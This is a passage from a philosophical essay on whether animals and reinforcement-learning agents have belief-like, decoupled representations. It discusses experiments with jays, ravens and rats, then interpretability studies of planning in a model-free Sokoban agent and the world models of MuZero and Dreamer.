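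The jays did neither and spread their caches evenly over the compartments. They did the same in a second experiment that compared food with no food. This is only weak evidence that jays can't plan, because planning for the tenth day required them to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day one. It also doesn't support compensatory caching, so the scrub-jays' behaviour still has no agreed explanation. Other species have done worse in similar experiments. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays, unlike scrub-jays, did not cache more where they had learned to expect no breakfast.

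The experiments with ravens and apes mostly concern tools. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017), ravens learned to knock food out of a box with a stone. The next day, with the box gone, they could choose between the stone and toys that were too light or bulky to work. The box came back 15 minutes later. Scientific American reports that the ravens chose the stone nearly 80 per cent of the time and successfully used the tools they had chosen 86 per cent of the time. They could also plan for bartering with a person and coped with delays of up to 17 hours. However, the sample was small, with only five birds according to National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017).

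Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated this study and an earlier one with great apes, and found that associative learning alone could produce this kind of behaviour. In training, the stone leads to food so often that it becomes attractive in itself. A raven may therefore prefer it to the toys without expecting the box to return. When the box returns, seeing it while holding the stone is enough to trigger the learned action, so the raven never has to represent the box in its absence. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans could pick out an object and exchange it for food after a considerable delay, but similarly acknowledges that they may have picked it because of how often it had earned them rewards.

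Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects 5 minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus 10 minutes after that. The useful tool depended on which apparatus the crows had seen, and they chose accordingly. A general liking for one object would not produce this result. But the crows had seen the apparatus only minutes before they chose, so their representation of it was cued, like that of the cat at the mouse-hole.

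Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, regards the results with jays, apes and ravens as inconsistent with the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. But a raven that already wants the food in the box has a present need, however long it must wait. The jays are better evidence against the hypothesis because they had already eaten. An urge to cache might explain why they stored food, but not why they favoured the compartment where no breakfast was served.

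Barton and Barrett seem too pessimistic in doubting that any experiment can show that an animal uses inner representations. They argue that results that fit this explanation cannot rule out the alternatives, but giving the jays only one chance to cache ruled out one alternative, and making the right tool depend on the apparatus ruled out another. Gärdenfors's claim that only humans plan for future needs is now doubtful, but the best evidence against it comes from a few small experiments with jays.

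### Whether belief needs detachment

A state can be belief-like without being detached. The woman who sees rain through the window believes that it is raining, and Gärdenfors says that the cat that hears crunching "comes to believe" there is a mouse in the closet. If the woman forgot the rain whenever she looked away, she would still believe that it was raining while she watched, but the belief would be of little use because she would forget it before she reached her umbrella. Most uses of a belief require it to outlast its cue, as the waiting cat's representation does, but a few minutes may be enough.

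Belief requires decoupling but not detachment. Detachment is also not enough to make a state belief-like, because a record that an ant could use only to walk home would not be belief-like however long it lasted.

There is still a reason to expect the two to occur together. An animal that finds a fruit tree while looking for shade may not be hungry until hours later, when the tree is out of sight. If it remembers the tree, it can go back for the fruit. The more needs an animal has, the more often something it notices while pursuing one will be useful for another, and the more it gains from remembering. An experimenter could test for both features at once by letting an animal that isn't hungry find a fruit tree while it shelters from the sun, then seeing whether it returns when it is hungry.

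## Whether decoupled states are enough for belief

Suppose a small worm has one kind of touch sensor. A touch makes it pull back when it is well fed but push forwards when it is starving, since whatever touched it may be food. Because the worm responds to one registered feature in two ways, it has a decoupled representation on a generous reading of Sterelny's definition. But hardly anyone would say it believes something is there.

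The worm is invented, but Christensen (2010) argues in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition* that decoupled representations, properly understood, are ubiquitous among multicellular animals, and that Sterelny's definition fails to capture belief-like representation. Neither claim establishes the other. Someone could accept that nearly every animal has decoupled states and conclude that belief-like states are very old, rather than that the definition is too weak. The ubiquity claim does more damage to Sterelny's evolutionary history than to his definition, because if decoupled states arrived with the first nervous systems, there is much less for hostile environments to explain.

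Christensen's estimate differs so much from Sterelny's, and even from Papineau's, that the disagreement can hardly be only about zoology. Much of it probably comes from how each of them counts states and responses. For instance, if the worm's hunger simply switches between two circuits, the worm has two pushmi-pullyu states and no decoupled state.

Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against Christensen and against Akins and Pollon's argument that detection systems can't explain much of the most basic behaviour. He thinks neither criticism calls for a major revision. But he grants that Sterelny gives few details of what lies between simple and complex control. He also grants that the boundary between input and output is sometimes less distinct than Sterelny suggests, because controlling behaviour often involves continuous coordination. A fish holding its place in a stream constantly adjusts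 its fins to the water pushing against it. We could call this one response or several hundred, and a definition that depends on the number of responses doesn't specify which count to use.

Christensen wants to modify Sterelny's framework, not abandon it. Two years earlier, in *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility*, Christensen (2008) complained that nobody agrees on what kind of information processing marks the beginning of cognition. The title indicates that his own candidate was representation based on models. If something like that is right, giving the worm a third or fourth response to touch would not bring it closer to belief, because it would still lack a way of working out a response from how things are.

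### States cut off from inference

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gave two marks of belief. Beliefs are available for inference, and people can normally become aware of what they believe and report it. He called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. He used "subdoxastic" for states that help produce beliefs but have neither mark.

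One of his examples comes from Julesz's experiments on depth perception. A person looks at two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one with each eye, and sees no depth. If the experimenter shifts a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch appears to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The person believes the patch looks nearer or further away but can't say why. Something in her visual system must have registered the shift, yet that state leads only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other aspects of what she sees. A vision scientist who believed the dots were out of line could have learned it from an instrument or a colleague, and could use it as a premise in an argument about almost anything.

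Lack of awareness alone doesn't explain why we hesitate to call such states beliefs. In experiments by Hess, men judged a woman more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, but they could not say what had changed. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked. Stich still thinks that they had no belief about the pupils beforehand. A man who also noticed that her earlobes were enlarged would not have concluded that several of her features were enlarged, though he could easily have done so if he had believed that her pupils were larger.

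The depth state has few uses of any kind, so Sterelny could agree that it isn't belief-like. Grammar is a harder case for him. Suppose a woman's brain stores a rule of her language, r, which reflects how people around her talk. Stich thinks it plausible that the mechanisms behind judgements of grammar are also central to speaking and understanding. If so, the stored rule helps her speak, understand others and judge whether a sentence is well formed. Now suppose she comes to believe that if r is a rule of her language, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she believed r, she would probably conclude that he was mistaken. Because her brain only stores r, she doesn't draw that conclusion, although both premises are in her head. The stored rule is therefore decoupled, since it serves several kinds of action, but it doesn't combine with her beliefs in inference.

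One might object that speaking, understanding and judging sentences are all parts of one activity, or that the brain keeps a separate store for each. Stich suspects that people don't store rules of grammar in this form. But the example still counts against the view that decoupling is enough for belief if it describes a possible state that would meet Sterelny's definition without being a belief. The rule seems to be such a state, though a defender could say that it is belief-like to a modest degree, since "belief-like" is a looser term than "belief".

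The philosopher Gilbert Harman, by contrast, argued that we infer how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that this inference starts from the stimulation of the retina. Since people use beliefs in inference, he saw some reason to say that we believe even these stimulations. Stich agrees that inference may reach that far down, but concludes that it can involve states that aren't beliefs. If we adopted Harman's usage, we would need a new word for the states we now call beliefs, because they would still differ from the other states used in inference in how widely they can combine.

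### What the poisoned rat knows

Gareth Evans drew a similar line between people and animals. Wright (1986) retells his example of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat sick. Evans warned against taking seriously the casual claim that the rat believes the food is poisonous, because beliefs essentially interact with desires and intentions to produce behaviour. A woman who believes that a packet contains poison can refuse to eat from it, warn a guest, or use it to bait a trap for mice, whereas the rat only avoids the food.

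Adams and Dickinson's rats did slightly more than that, since their aversion to a food also made them press the lever less for it. This is doubtful evidence of a belief about poison, though, because the rats may simply have stopped wanting the food. What they knew about the lever is a better candidate for a belief, since they combined it with their new dislike to respond in a way nobody had trained.

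That is a small piece of inference, and it may not be inference at all. Papineau describes how animals can get some of the same benefits without it. If a rat regularly passes a landmark on the way to food, it comes to value reaching the landmark, and it can then learn new behaviour that leads there. By linking such steps, an animal can reach a distant goal without combining two pieces of causal knowledge. Papineau thinks the more important change came when causal knowledge stopped being merely a disposition to act and became available for open-ended inference. He isn't sure whether this happened in several animals or only in our recent ancestors.

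A hiker who knows that a stream runs to the village and that the village has a telephone can follow the stream to call for help. She can also infer that dye poured into the stream will reach the village, or that the villagers should not drink from it if a sheep has died upstream. A rat that had come to value the stream because it leads to food would follow it too, but valuing the stream would give the rat no reason to expect either of these things.

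### Recombining the parts of a thought

Inference usually requires a thought to have parts. The hiker can combine two pieces of knowledge about the village because the same idea of the village occurs in both. Evans developed this point into the Generality Constraint, which in its strict form requires a genuine thinker to be able to combine its concepts of things with its concepts of properties in every admissible way. Someone who can think that John is tall and that Mary is hungry must also be able to think that John is hungry and that Mary is tall.

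Suppose a baboon has concepts of ten other baboons and of six conditions they can be in, such as angry, injured or asleep. The strict constraint then requires it to be able to form all 10 × 6 = 60 combinations. As with the vervet's general eagle state, the baboon needs fewer representations, because it can use 16 concepts in place of 60 separate states.

Elisabeth Camp thinks that most animals can recombine their concepts, but only when something suitable affects them, such as a stimulus that more or less directly indicates the state of affairs in question or a present need like hunger. People can do it whenever they like. Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, divides each of Camp's two kinds in two, considering only external stimuli:

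- **Narrow causal-counterfactual recombination:** the animal can think that something has a property only when present stimuli indicate that it has it here and now.
- **Broad causal-counterfactual recombination:** present stimuli may also indicate what is true at another time or place, as a fresh track indicates that a wolf went by earlier, provided that the animal has learned to treat them as signs or does so innately.
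- **Lean spontaneous recombination:** the animal needs no sign at all, but it can think only of states of affairs that it has experienced or represents innately.
- **Robust spontaneous recombination:** the animal can also form combinations it has never come across.

If the baboon has met 25 of its 60 combinations, lean recombination lets it think of any of those 25 at any time, while robust recombination lets it think of any of the 60. Narrow recombination would let it represent a new combination, such as the oldest male asleep, but only while it was looking at him.

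The rats with the lever don't fit neatly on this scale. If they combined representations to work out that pressing would now bring a food they disliked, they went beyond anything they had experienced, which resembles robust recombination. But they did it with the lever in front of them, and there is no evidence that they could have done it elsewhere. So freedom from present stimuli and freedom from past experience may be separate abilities, and inference depends more on freedom from past experience. A woman who sees rain can infer that the picnic is off even if she can't think about rain on a dry day.

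The strict Generality Constraint seems too demanding a test for belief-like states. Danón notes that the evidence suggests animals can recombine their concepts only to a limited extent, and she treats having a concept as a matter of degree. Stich notes that even people don't draw every logically permissible inference, and that some may be psychologically impossible for them. The woman's belief about the rain differs from her stored rule of grammar in that it can combine with many things she has learned for other reasons. A state that can combine with only a few such things is still less isolated than the rule.

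### Whether belief needs desire beside it

If beliefs produce action only together with desires, an animal with belief-like states must also have something that sets its aims. Sterelny thinks that drives set these aims in most animals. According to Spurrett, Sterelny takes a drive to signal a departure from the body's normal balance, often through a feeling such as thirst. For Sterelny, a preference involves representing a state of the outside world as a goal and being able to reason about how to reach it. He considers moves in games like bridge and chess the clearest examples of preferences.

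Sterelny gives an evolutionary reason for the difference. Animals have to form beliefs about a world that contains mimics and camouflage. Inside a body, all the parts depend on the same survival and reproduction, so deceptive signals between them would bring no advantage. A shortage of water has physiological side effects, which selection can turn into clear, reliable signals. Sterelny therefore expects the inner environment to be transparent. If two drives conflict, a built-in ranking can decide between them. An animal that feels thirsty and drinks would gain little from also having preferences about drinks.

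Spurrett replies that honest signals can still be hard to read. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugar. The signals from salt receptors are ambiguous because they also depend on how much sodium the body already contains. Information about temperature comes from several types of receptor spread unevenly over the skin. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, and the cheeks have about four. The lips have almost no cold receptors. The body has to combine these signals to find out how warm it is. By Sterelny's own reasoning, an environment like this is translucent and favours robust tracking.

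Even a perfect signal of need would often leave open what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and a thirsty one can drink or eat something moist. Each option has its own drawbacks and risks. Suppose that thirst outranks hunger in an animal that needs both food and water. A waterhole offers 10 units of water and no food, while a fruit tree offers 7 units of water and 8 of food. If the animal acts only on its highest-ranking drive and looks for the most water, it goes to the waterhole. But if a unit of each is worth the same, the tree is worth 15 and the waterhole 10. Even if water is worth twice as much as food, the tree is worth 22 and the waterhole 20. The waterhole is the better choice only when a unit of water is worth more than about 2.7 units of food.

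These numbers are invented, and a fixed ranking may well be good enough for an animal that rarely faces such choices. Sterelny also knows that actions have several benefits and drawbacks at once. But an animal with many options needs some way of comparing them. Spurrett suggests a general sensitivity to reward, which natural selection sets up and experience adjusts. He thinks this is closer than Sterelny's preferences to what people ordinarily mean by desire. Wanting one thing more than another means being more strongly moved towards it, whether or not one can plan how to get it.

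Papineau doubts that there is a sharp line between drives and preferences. Sterelny says that preferences free motivation from immediate feelings of reward. In response, Papineau cites the case of Elliott, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had lost much of his emotional response to real and imagined situations. Elliott could reflect on an everyday choice for up to half an hour without deciding. Sterelny also says that preferences, unlike drives, can aim at changes in the outside world, but the male sex drive aims at fertilisation, not just at lowering a hormone level. Many birds and mammals can also learn new wants, in the way that the rat comes to value the landmark.

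Sterelny's remaining contrast is about motives that act together. Chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries while mating, apparently because they want to avoid detection as well as to mate, and sparrows call others to join them at a risky feeding place. Papineau would expect motives to act together in any animal, since an animal that can eat and watch for predators at the same time can act on both motives. He concludes that humans want a wider range of things than other animals mainly because they can represent a wider range of things.

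Hunger and the need to cool down are sufficient motives for Papineau's motivational test. An animal could therefore have belief-like states without having preferences in Sterelny's sense, so belief depends less on preference than it first appears.

### What makes a state directive

A drive can have various effects on an animal without representing anything as its goal. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) proposes that a state that shapes behaviour is a representation, and not merely a trigger, if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. The heart helps to distribute oxygen, but only by contracting and moving the blood, so saying that it commands the blood to deliver oxygen adds nothing. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, can produce a grasp with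 different fingers and from different starting positions. Ward thinks that saying the state represents grasping explains why the outcome stays the same while the movements vary.

By "specific" Ward means, roughly, that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. States that maintain balance contribute to throwing a ball, but also to nearly everything else a standing animal does, so they don't represent throwing. The state also only has to be able to work through different behaviours. If a monkey has always grasped in the same way because nothing has ever obstructed it, but would use other fingers after an injury, its state still meets this requirement.

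Papineau's test for a belief-like state varies the animal's motive. Ward's test for a directive representation instead holds the directive state fixed and varies the circumstances, to see whether the animal changes its behaviour and still gets the same result. For example, someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. The best option depends on the time of day and what else there is to do, and beliefs can supply that information.

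Ward's test is much easier to pass than Sterelny's requirements for preferences. If a single state makes a cold animal shiver, huddle or move, depending on which will warm it, that state could be a directive representation even if the animal never plans. Ward rightly lists biological drives among the states whose status is unclear, since shivering may have its own mechanism. But if one state controls all three behaviours, it seems good enough to pair with belief-like states.

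Like every test that counts behaviours, this one depends on how finely we divide them. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are different behaviours, the heart has several ways of circulating the blood and counts as a representation after all. Dividing behaviour finely enough makes nearly everything decoupled, whereas in the redescription objection to Sterelny's vervets, dividing the monkey's states finely enough left none of them decoupled. Ward suggests that the purposes of an explanation might fix how finely we divide behaviour, but admits that a state could then be a representation for one purpose and not for another. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently, but she thinks this may lead to a further problem of the same kind.

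### How much is enough

Read literally, Sterelny's definition draws a sharp line, since a state either has the function of controlling one particular behaviour or it does not. But guiding one more behaviour does not make a state much more like a belief, whether the number rises from one to two or from twenty-nine to thirty. The number and independence of its cues can also vary gradually. If breadth were all that mattered, "believes" would work like "tall", with clear cases at both ends and no exact point at which it starts to apply.

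A gradual change in anatomy and physiology doesn't rule out a difference in kind between psychological states. Ward quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge, who accepts that there is a anatomical and physiological continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision. Burge still thinks that explaining mammalian vision requires a distinctive kind of psychological state, though there are borderline cases. Stich sees no minimum resemblance to belief that a state must have before we can say it represents something, because how much is needed depends on what we want to explain. But he thinks the boundary around belief itself marks an important psychological difference.

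The best candidate for such a boundary is the ability to combine separately acquired information, because greater breadth doesn't guarantee it. The worm could have a thousand responses to touch, each for a different mixture of hunger, temperature and light, and still be unable to use what it had learned in one situation to work out what to do in another. This ability also varies in range, as Danón's grades show, so the boundary isn't exact, but it explains why some very versatile creatures seem to have no beliefs.

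People aren't always clear cases either. Minds Online's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes someone on a skywalk who behaves in some ways as if she believes she is safe, but trembles and sweats as if she were in danger. It also describes Ben, whose more intellectual behaviour fits a belief that a bridge is closed, while the rest of his behaviour fits a belief that it is open. The essay credits such people with two belief-like states and asks what they actually believe. A dispositionalist, for whom believing something means fitting the typical pattern of a believer well enough, can say that they fit the pattern in some respects and not in others. For a realist like Sterelny, there are further facts about which inner states are at work and what each can do, but these may not give a simple yes or no answer.

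Sterelny and the interpretationists differ most clearly over a system that is broad but shallow, such as a house with automatic controls. The house detects rain through a roof gauge, a windowpane sensor and a weather service. Depending on what else is happening, it then shuts the windows, cancels the sprinklers, pulls in the awning or warns the owner before she goes out. An engineer has programmed each response separately, and the house can't infer that the cellar may flood or that the washing will get wet.

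For an interpretationist such as Dennett, successful prediction is enough for belief. *Evolution and Self Evidence* (Robinson 1996) uses Dennett's own label, "mild realism", for his version of the view, since he does not deny that there are beliefs. We can predict all four of the house's responses by assuming that it thinks it is raining and wants to keep things dry. But the same assumption would lead us to expect it to close the cellar hatch, which it leaves open. Someone who knew the engineer's four rules would predict the house's behavior better. So an interpretationist can say that the house has a belief about rain for the purpose of predicting its windows, while admitting that the belief explains very little else.

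For Sterelny, whether the house has a belief-like state would depend on its wiring. If the three sensors feed a single state that all four controls consult, that state tracks rain and isn't tied to any one response, so it meets his definition of a decoupled representation. If each control has its own connections to the sensors, there is no such state, even if the house behaves exactly the same. We can't tell these arrangements apart just by predicting the house's behavior, as long as nobody damages or changes it. We therefore learn more about how the house works from Sterelny's view than from prediction alone. But his view also implies that the house with a shared state has something belief-like, which is awkward, because that state is as isolated from inference as the rule of grammar. A realist who thinks belief requires inference would deny that the house has beliefs under either arrangement.

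Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, offers a form of realism that puts less weight on how many uses a single state has. He asks what makes a simple detector a mental representation, not what we ordinarily mean by belief. The detector must help to explain intelligent behaviour within a larger cognitive architecture, and must do so partly through its connection with what it detects. Its role must also depend on distinctively cognitive processing, such as adjusting a network's connections in response to its errors. The house fails this last condition because the engineer did all the adjusting. A state with only a few uses could still qualify if it had acquired them by learning within a suitable architecture.

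Interpretationists and realists disagree less about systems that cope with many new combinations of facts. In principle, a system could have a separate rule for every situation and so behave as if it had beliefs without combining any inner states. But it would need about a million rules (2²⁰) to cover 20 yes-or-no facts, and more than a million billion to cover 50. No animal could acquire so many rules one at a time. If attributing beliefs to a creature lets us predict what it will do across a large and varied sample of new situations, it very probably has inner states that it can combine. The house gives us no such evidence, because it has only four responses to rain and the engineer thought of all of them.

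## Reinforcement-learning agents

An engineer programmed each of the automatic house's four responses to rain. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns its responses through training on reward, and even its designers may not know what inner states the training has produced. But researchers can read and change every activation in such an agent, which they can't do with a rat's brain. They can also build agents that differ in exactly the property that Sterelny's distinction is about.

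### Three kinds of agent

A model-free agent stores an estimate of the reward to expect from each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't store what the action leads to. A model-based agent stores how its actions change the world and what reward each situation brings. To decide, it simulates possible futures and picks the action that leads to the best one. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), animals can use both methods, which depend on partly different brain areas.

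The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies between them. For each situation, the agent stores how often it can expect to be in every other situation later on, given how it usually behaves. It stores rewards separately. The value of a situation s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there. As *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) explains, an agent that keeps behaving in the same way needs to relearn only R when rewards change.

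An invented example shows how the three agents differ. A robot starts each trial in a hall, where it can press a button or walk into a corridor. Pressing the button gives a reward of 4 and ends the trial. The corridor leads to a storeroom, which gives a reward of 10. The hall, the corridor and the storeroom are the three states, and for simplicity later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With practice, all three agents learn to walk into the corridor.

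An experimenter then changes either the reward or the path. To change the reward, she cuts the storeroom's reward to 1 and puts the robot straight into the storeroom a few times, so that it learns of the change. To change the path, she leaves the reward at 10 but makes the corridor lead out of the building, and puts the robot in the corridor a few times. In both cases, the robot then starts from the hall again.

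| | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it has stored about walking** | Walking is worth 10 | Walking brings one visit to the corridor and one to the storeroom; the storeroom pays 10 | The hall leads to the corridor and the corridor to the storeroom; the storeroom pays 10 |
| **Value of walking after the reward change** | 10, so it walks | 1, so it presses the button | 1, so it presses the button |
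| **Value of walking after the path change** | 10, so it walks | 10, so it walks | 0, so it presses the button |

The model-free agent has learned that the storeroom is now worth only 1, but it updates its figure for walking from the hall only when it makes that walk. Suppose each experience moves a figure halfway towards the value of the next state. The figure for walking is still 10 after the first trip, because the corridor's figure has not yet fallen when the robot enters it. Over the next three trips the figure for walking drops to 7.75, 5.5 and 3.8, so the robot makes four bad trips before it presses the button. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) reports the same pattern in simulations where the reward moved. Model-free agents kept going to the old location for many episodes, while agents with a successor representation changed their behaviour much sooner.

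After the path change, the successor-representation agent does no better than the model-free agent. The robot has learned that the corridor no longer leads to the storeroom, but its record for the hall still includes a visit to the storeroom. At the same learning rate, both agents make two wasted trips as the value of walking falls from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5.

The reward change is the robot's equivalent of outcome devaluation, since the robot learns that an outcome has lost its value without performing the action that produces it. A purely model-free agent fails, as Adams's overtrained rats did. But an agent that uses the successor representation passes, and *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) notes that this representation can handle simple devaluation experiments. A rat that passes may therefore have a record of where its actions usually lead but be unable to work out the consequences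 of a change along the way.

Changing the path is a harder test, and Momennejad and others tried both changes on people. As *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes the experiment, one starting state led in two steps to 10 dollars and another led in two steps to 1 dollar. Without revisiting the starting states, half the participants then learned that the two payments had been swapped, and the other half learned that the middle states now led to each other's endings. People adjusted to both changes, but significantly better to the change in payments. This suggests a mixture of methods, but partial adjustment to a new path doesn't prove that people use a model, because a successor representation that tracks uncertainty in its estimates also adjusted partially in simulations.

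*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a third kind of change, which affects only rewards but should change the best route from a later state. Suppose the robot's corridor has a side door to a cupboard that used to be empty and now holds a reward of 20. The robot has never gone into the cupboard, so its successor representation multiplies 20 by zero visits. People found such changes about as hard as changed paths, which is difficult to explain if they were relying only on a model.

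In the model-free agent, the figure of 10 combines a fact about the building with the value of its contents, and its only use is to make walking more likely. It resembles a pushmi-pullyu representation. The model-based agent's record that the corridor leads to the storeroom is decoupled, because the robot would use the same record to approach the storeroom or to avoid it, depending on the reward there. If we treat reward as the robot's motive, this record passes Papineau's test. The successor representation passes only in part, because its record doesn't depend on any particular reward but does depend on how the robot usually moves.

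This comparison doesn't settle what habits are. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some researchers now dispute that habits are model-free learning and explain them by repetition instead. On that view, a rat could press a lever out of habit without having stored any value for pressing it.

### Planning inside a model-free agent

"Model-free" describes what designers build into an agent, but a large network may learn more than that. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

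The agent is a recurrent network, so it carries activations over from one step to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates the layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the agent would next step onto each square, and from which side. They also trained probes to predict whether it would push a box off each square, and in which direction. The main probes received only the 32 numbers for the square being predicted, from one layer. They did far better than probes given the board but not the network's activations. Together, the main probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

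To find out whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues changed its activations. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

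| Success of the intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied widely, so the evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer. In the third layer, it is strong for both kinds of route. Bush and colleagues' examples also suggest that the interventions worked by changing the plan, since the probes then decoded a different route for the rest of the level.

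Other results fit this interpretation. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, the plans decoded by the probes became steadily more accurate. When they blocked a planned route with a new wall, the network formed another plan. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, keeping the old plan in two of the five examples. The network even formed plans on boards where the agent was absent and no move could have any effect, so these states are more than the last stage before a movement.

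Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how a similar network builds its plans. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for every square, which makes 96 channels. In 59 of them, activity at a square indicated that the agent or a box would later leave it in a particular direction. Removing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

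The network's weights extend these routes square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, until the routes meet. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and removes it. The weights contain part of a transition model, since they encode where each move takes a box. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but after Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it could solve a 40 × 40 level.

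The plans are more like intentions than beliefs, because they represent what the agent is going to do. The agent's knowledge of how boxes move is a better candidate for a belief-like state. If we count connection weights as dispositions, this knowledge may consist only of dispositions, as Papineau suspected of a rat's knowledge about a lever. But it isn't tied to one response, because it contributes to many different routes on boards the agent has never seen. It does serve only one end, getting boxes onto targets.

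### Maps and models tied to reward

An earlier study, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), had already found spatial memory that nobody designed. Its agents could sense only their own movement and had to reach a point at a certain distance and direction. They succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in new environments, drew on roughly 1,000 steps of past experience, and took short cuts. Such an agent needs only a running sum of its movements, like the ant's, to know how far away its target is, but that sum doesn't include where the walls are. The agents' memories also contained maps of their surroundings.

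These maps may well be detached, since a wall that the agent touched hundreds of steps ago is neither present nor recently signalled. They are weaker evidence of decoupling, because they were selective and depended on the task, which was always to reach a point.

Agents with explicit world models differ in how closely those models depend on reward. MuZero, which learned to play chess, Go and Atari video games at a very high level, searches through possible futures using a model that it has learned. But *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) shows that its training measures only three kinds of error, added up over K steps into the future:

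loss = Σₖ (policy error + value error + reward error).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the model of how one state leads to the next has no target of its own. The model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect these three predictions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) treats value equivalence as the goal of such models. A value-equivalent model gives the same values for acting as the real environment does, for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

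If the robot's hall had two more doors, each leading to a room that gave no reward, a value-equivalent model could represent the two rooms as one. If one room later gave a reward of 20, the robot couldn't use the model to tell which door to take. Dalla Riva's result about perception has the same consequence. Jinke He (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's model is also poor at evaluating policies unlike those it has learned from. The agent's search partly compensates by favouring actions for which the model is more accurate. So MuZero's model is decoupled from particular moves, but it may be of little use for a new purpose.

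DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and others presented in 2023, trains its model to reconstruct what the agent senses as well as to predict reward, so details that don't affect reward can still shape the model. Its successor, Dreamer 4, further separates learning about the world from learning about reward. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how its model first learns to predict video from actions. The agent then learns to predict rewards and choose actions for particular tasks, and after that it practises in futures simulated by the model. Because the model is learned before any reward is introduced, its contents can't come from reward, which makes it the best candidate of these models for something belief-like.

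### A theorem about general agents

All these results concern particular agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however its designers built or trained it.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can observe every state and can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one room and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Given a goal, the agent always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. It counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success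 is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, a competent agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as an ideal agent would.

Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate p̂ for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If p is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. Greater goal depth can make up for a higher failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an ideal agent, but on goals of depth 1,001, allows a slightly more precise estimate of p.

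A tester can extract the model by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent presses either a red or a blue button, then tries the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Its choice of button shows which outcome it treats as more likely, so the tester doesn't need to observe the attempts.

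When k is 6, the door will open more than six times with probability 0.65, so an ideal agent presses blue. When k is 7, the door will open at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the agent switches to red. The extraction procedure subtracts a half from this switch point and divides by the number of attempts, giving an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8 with ten attempts, so less competent agents give less precise estimates.

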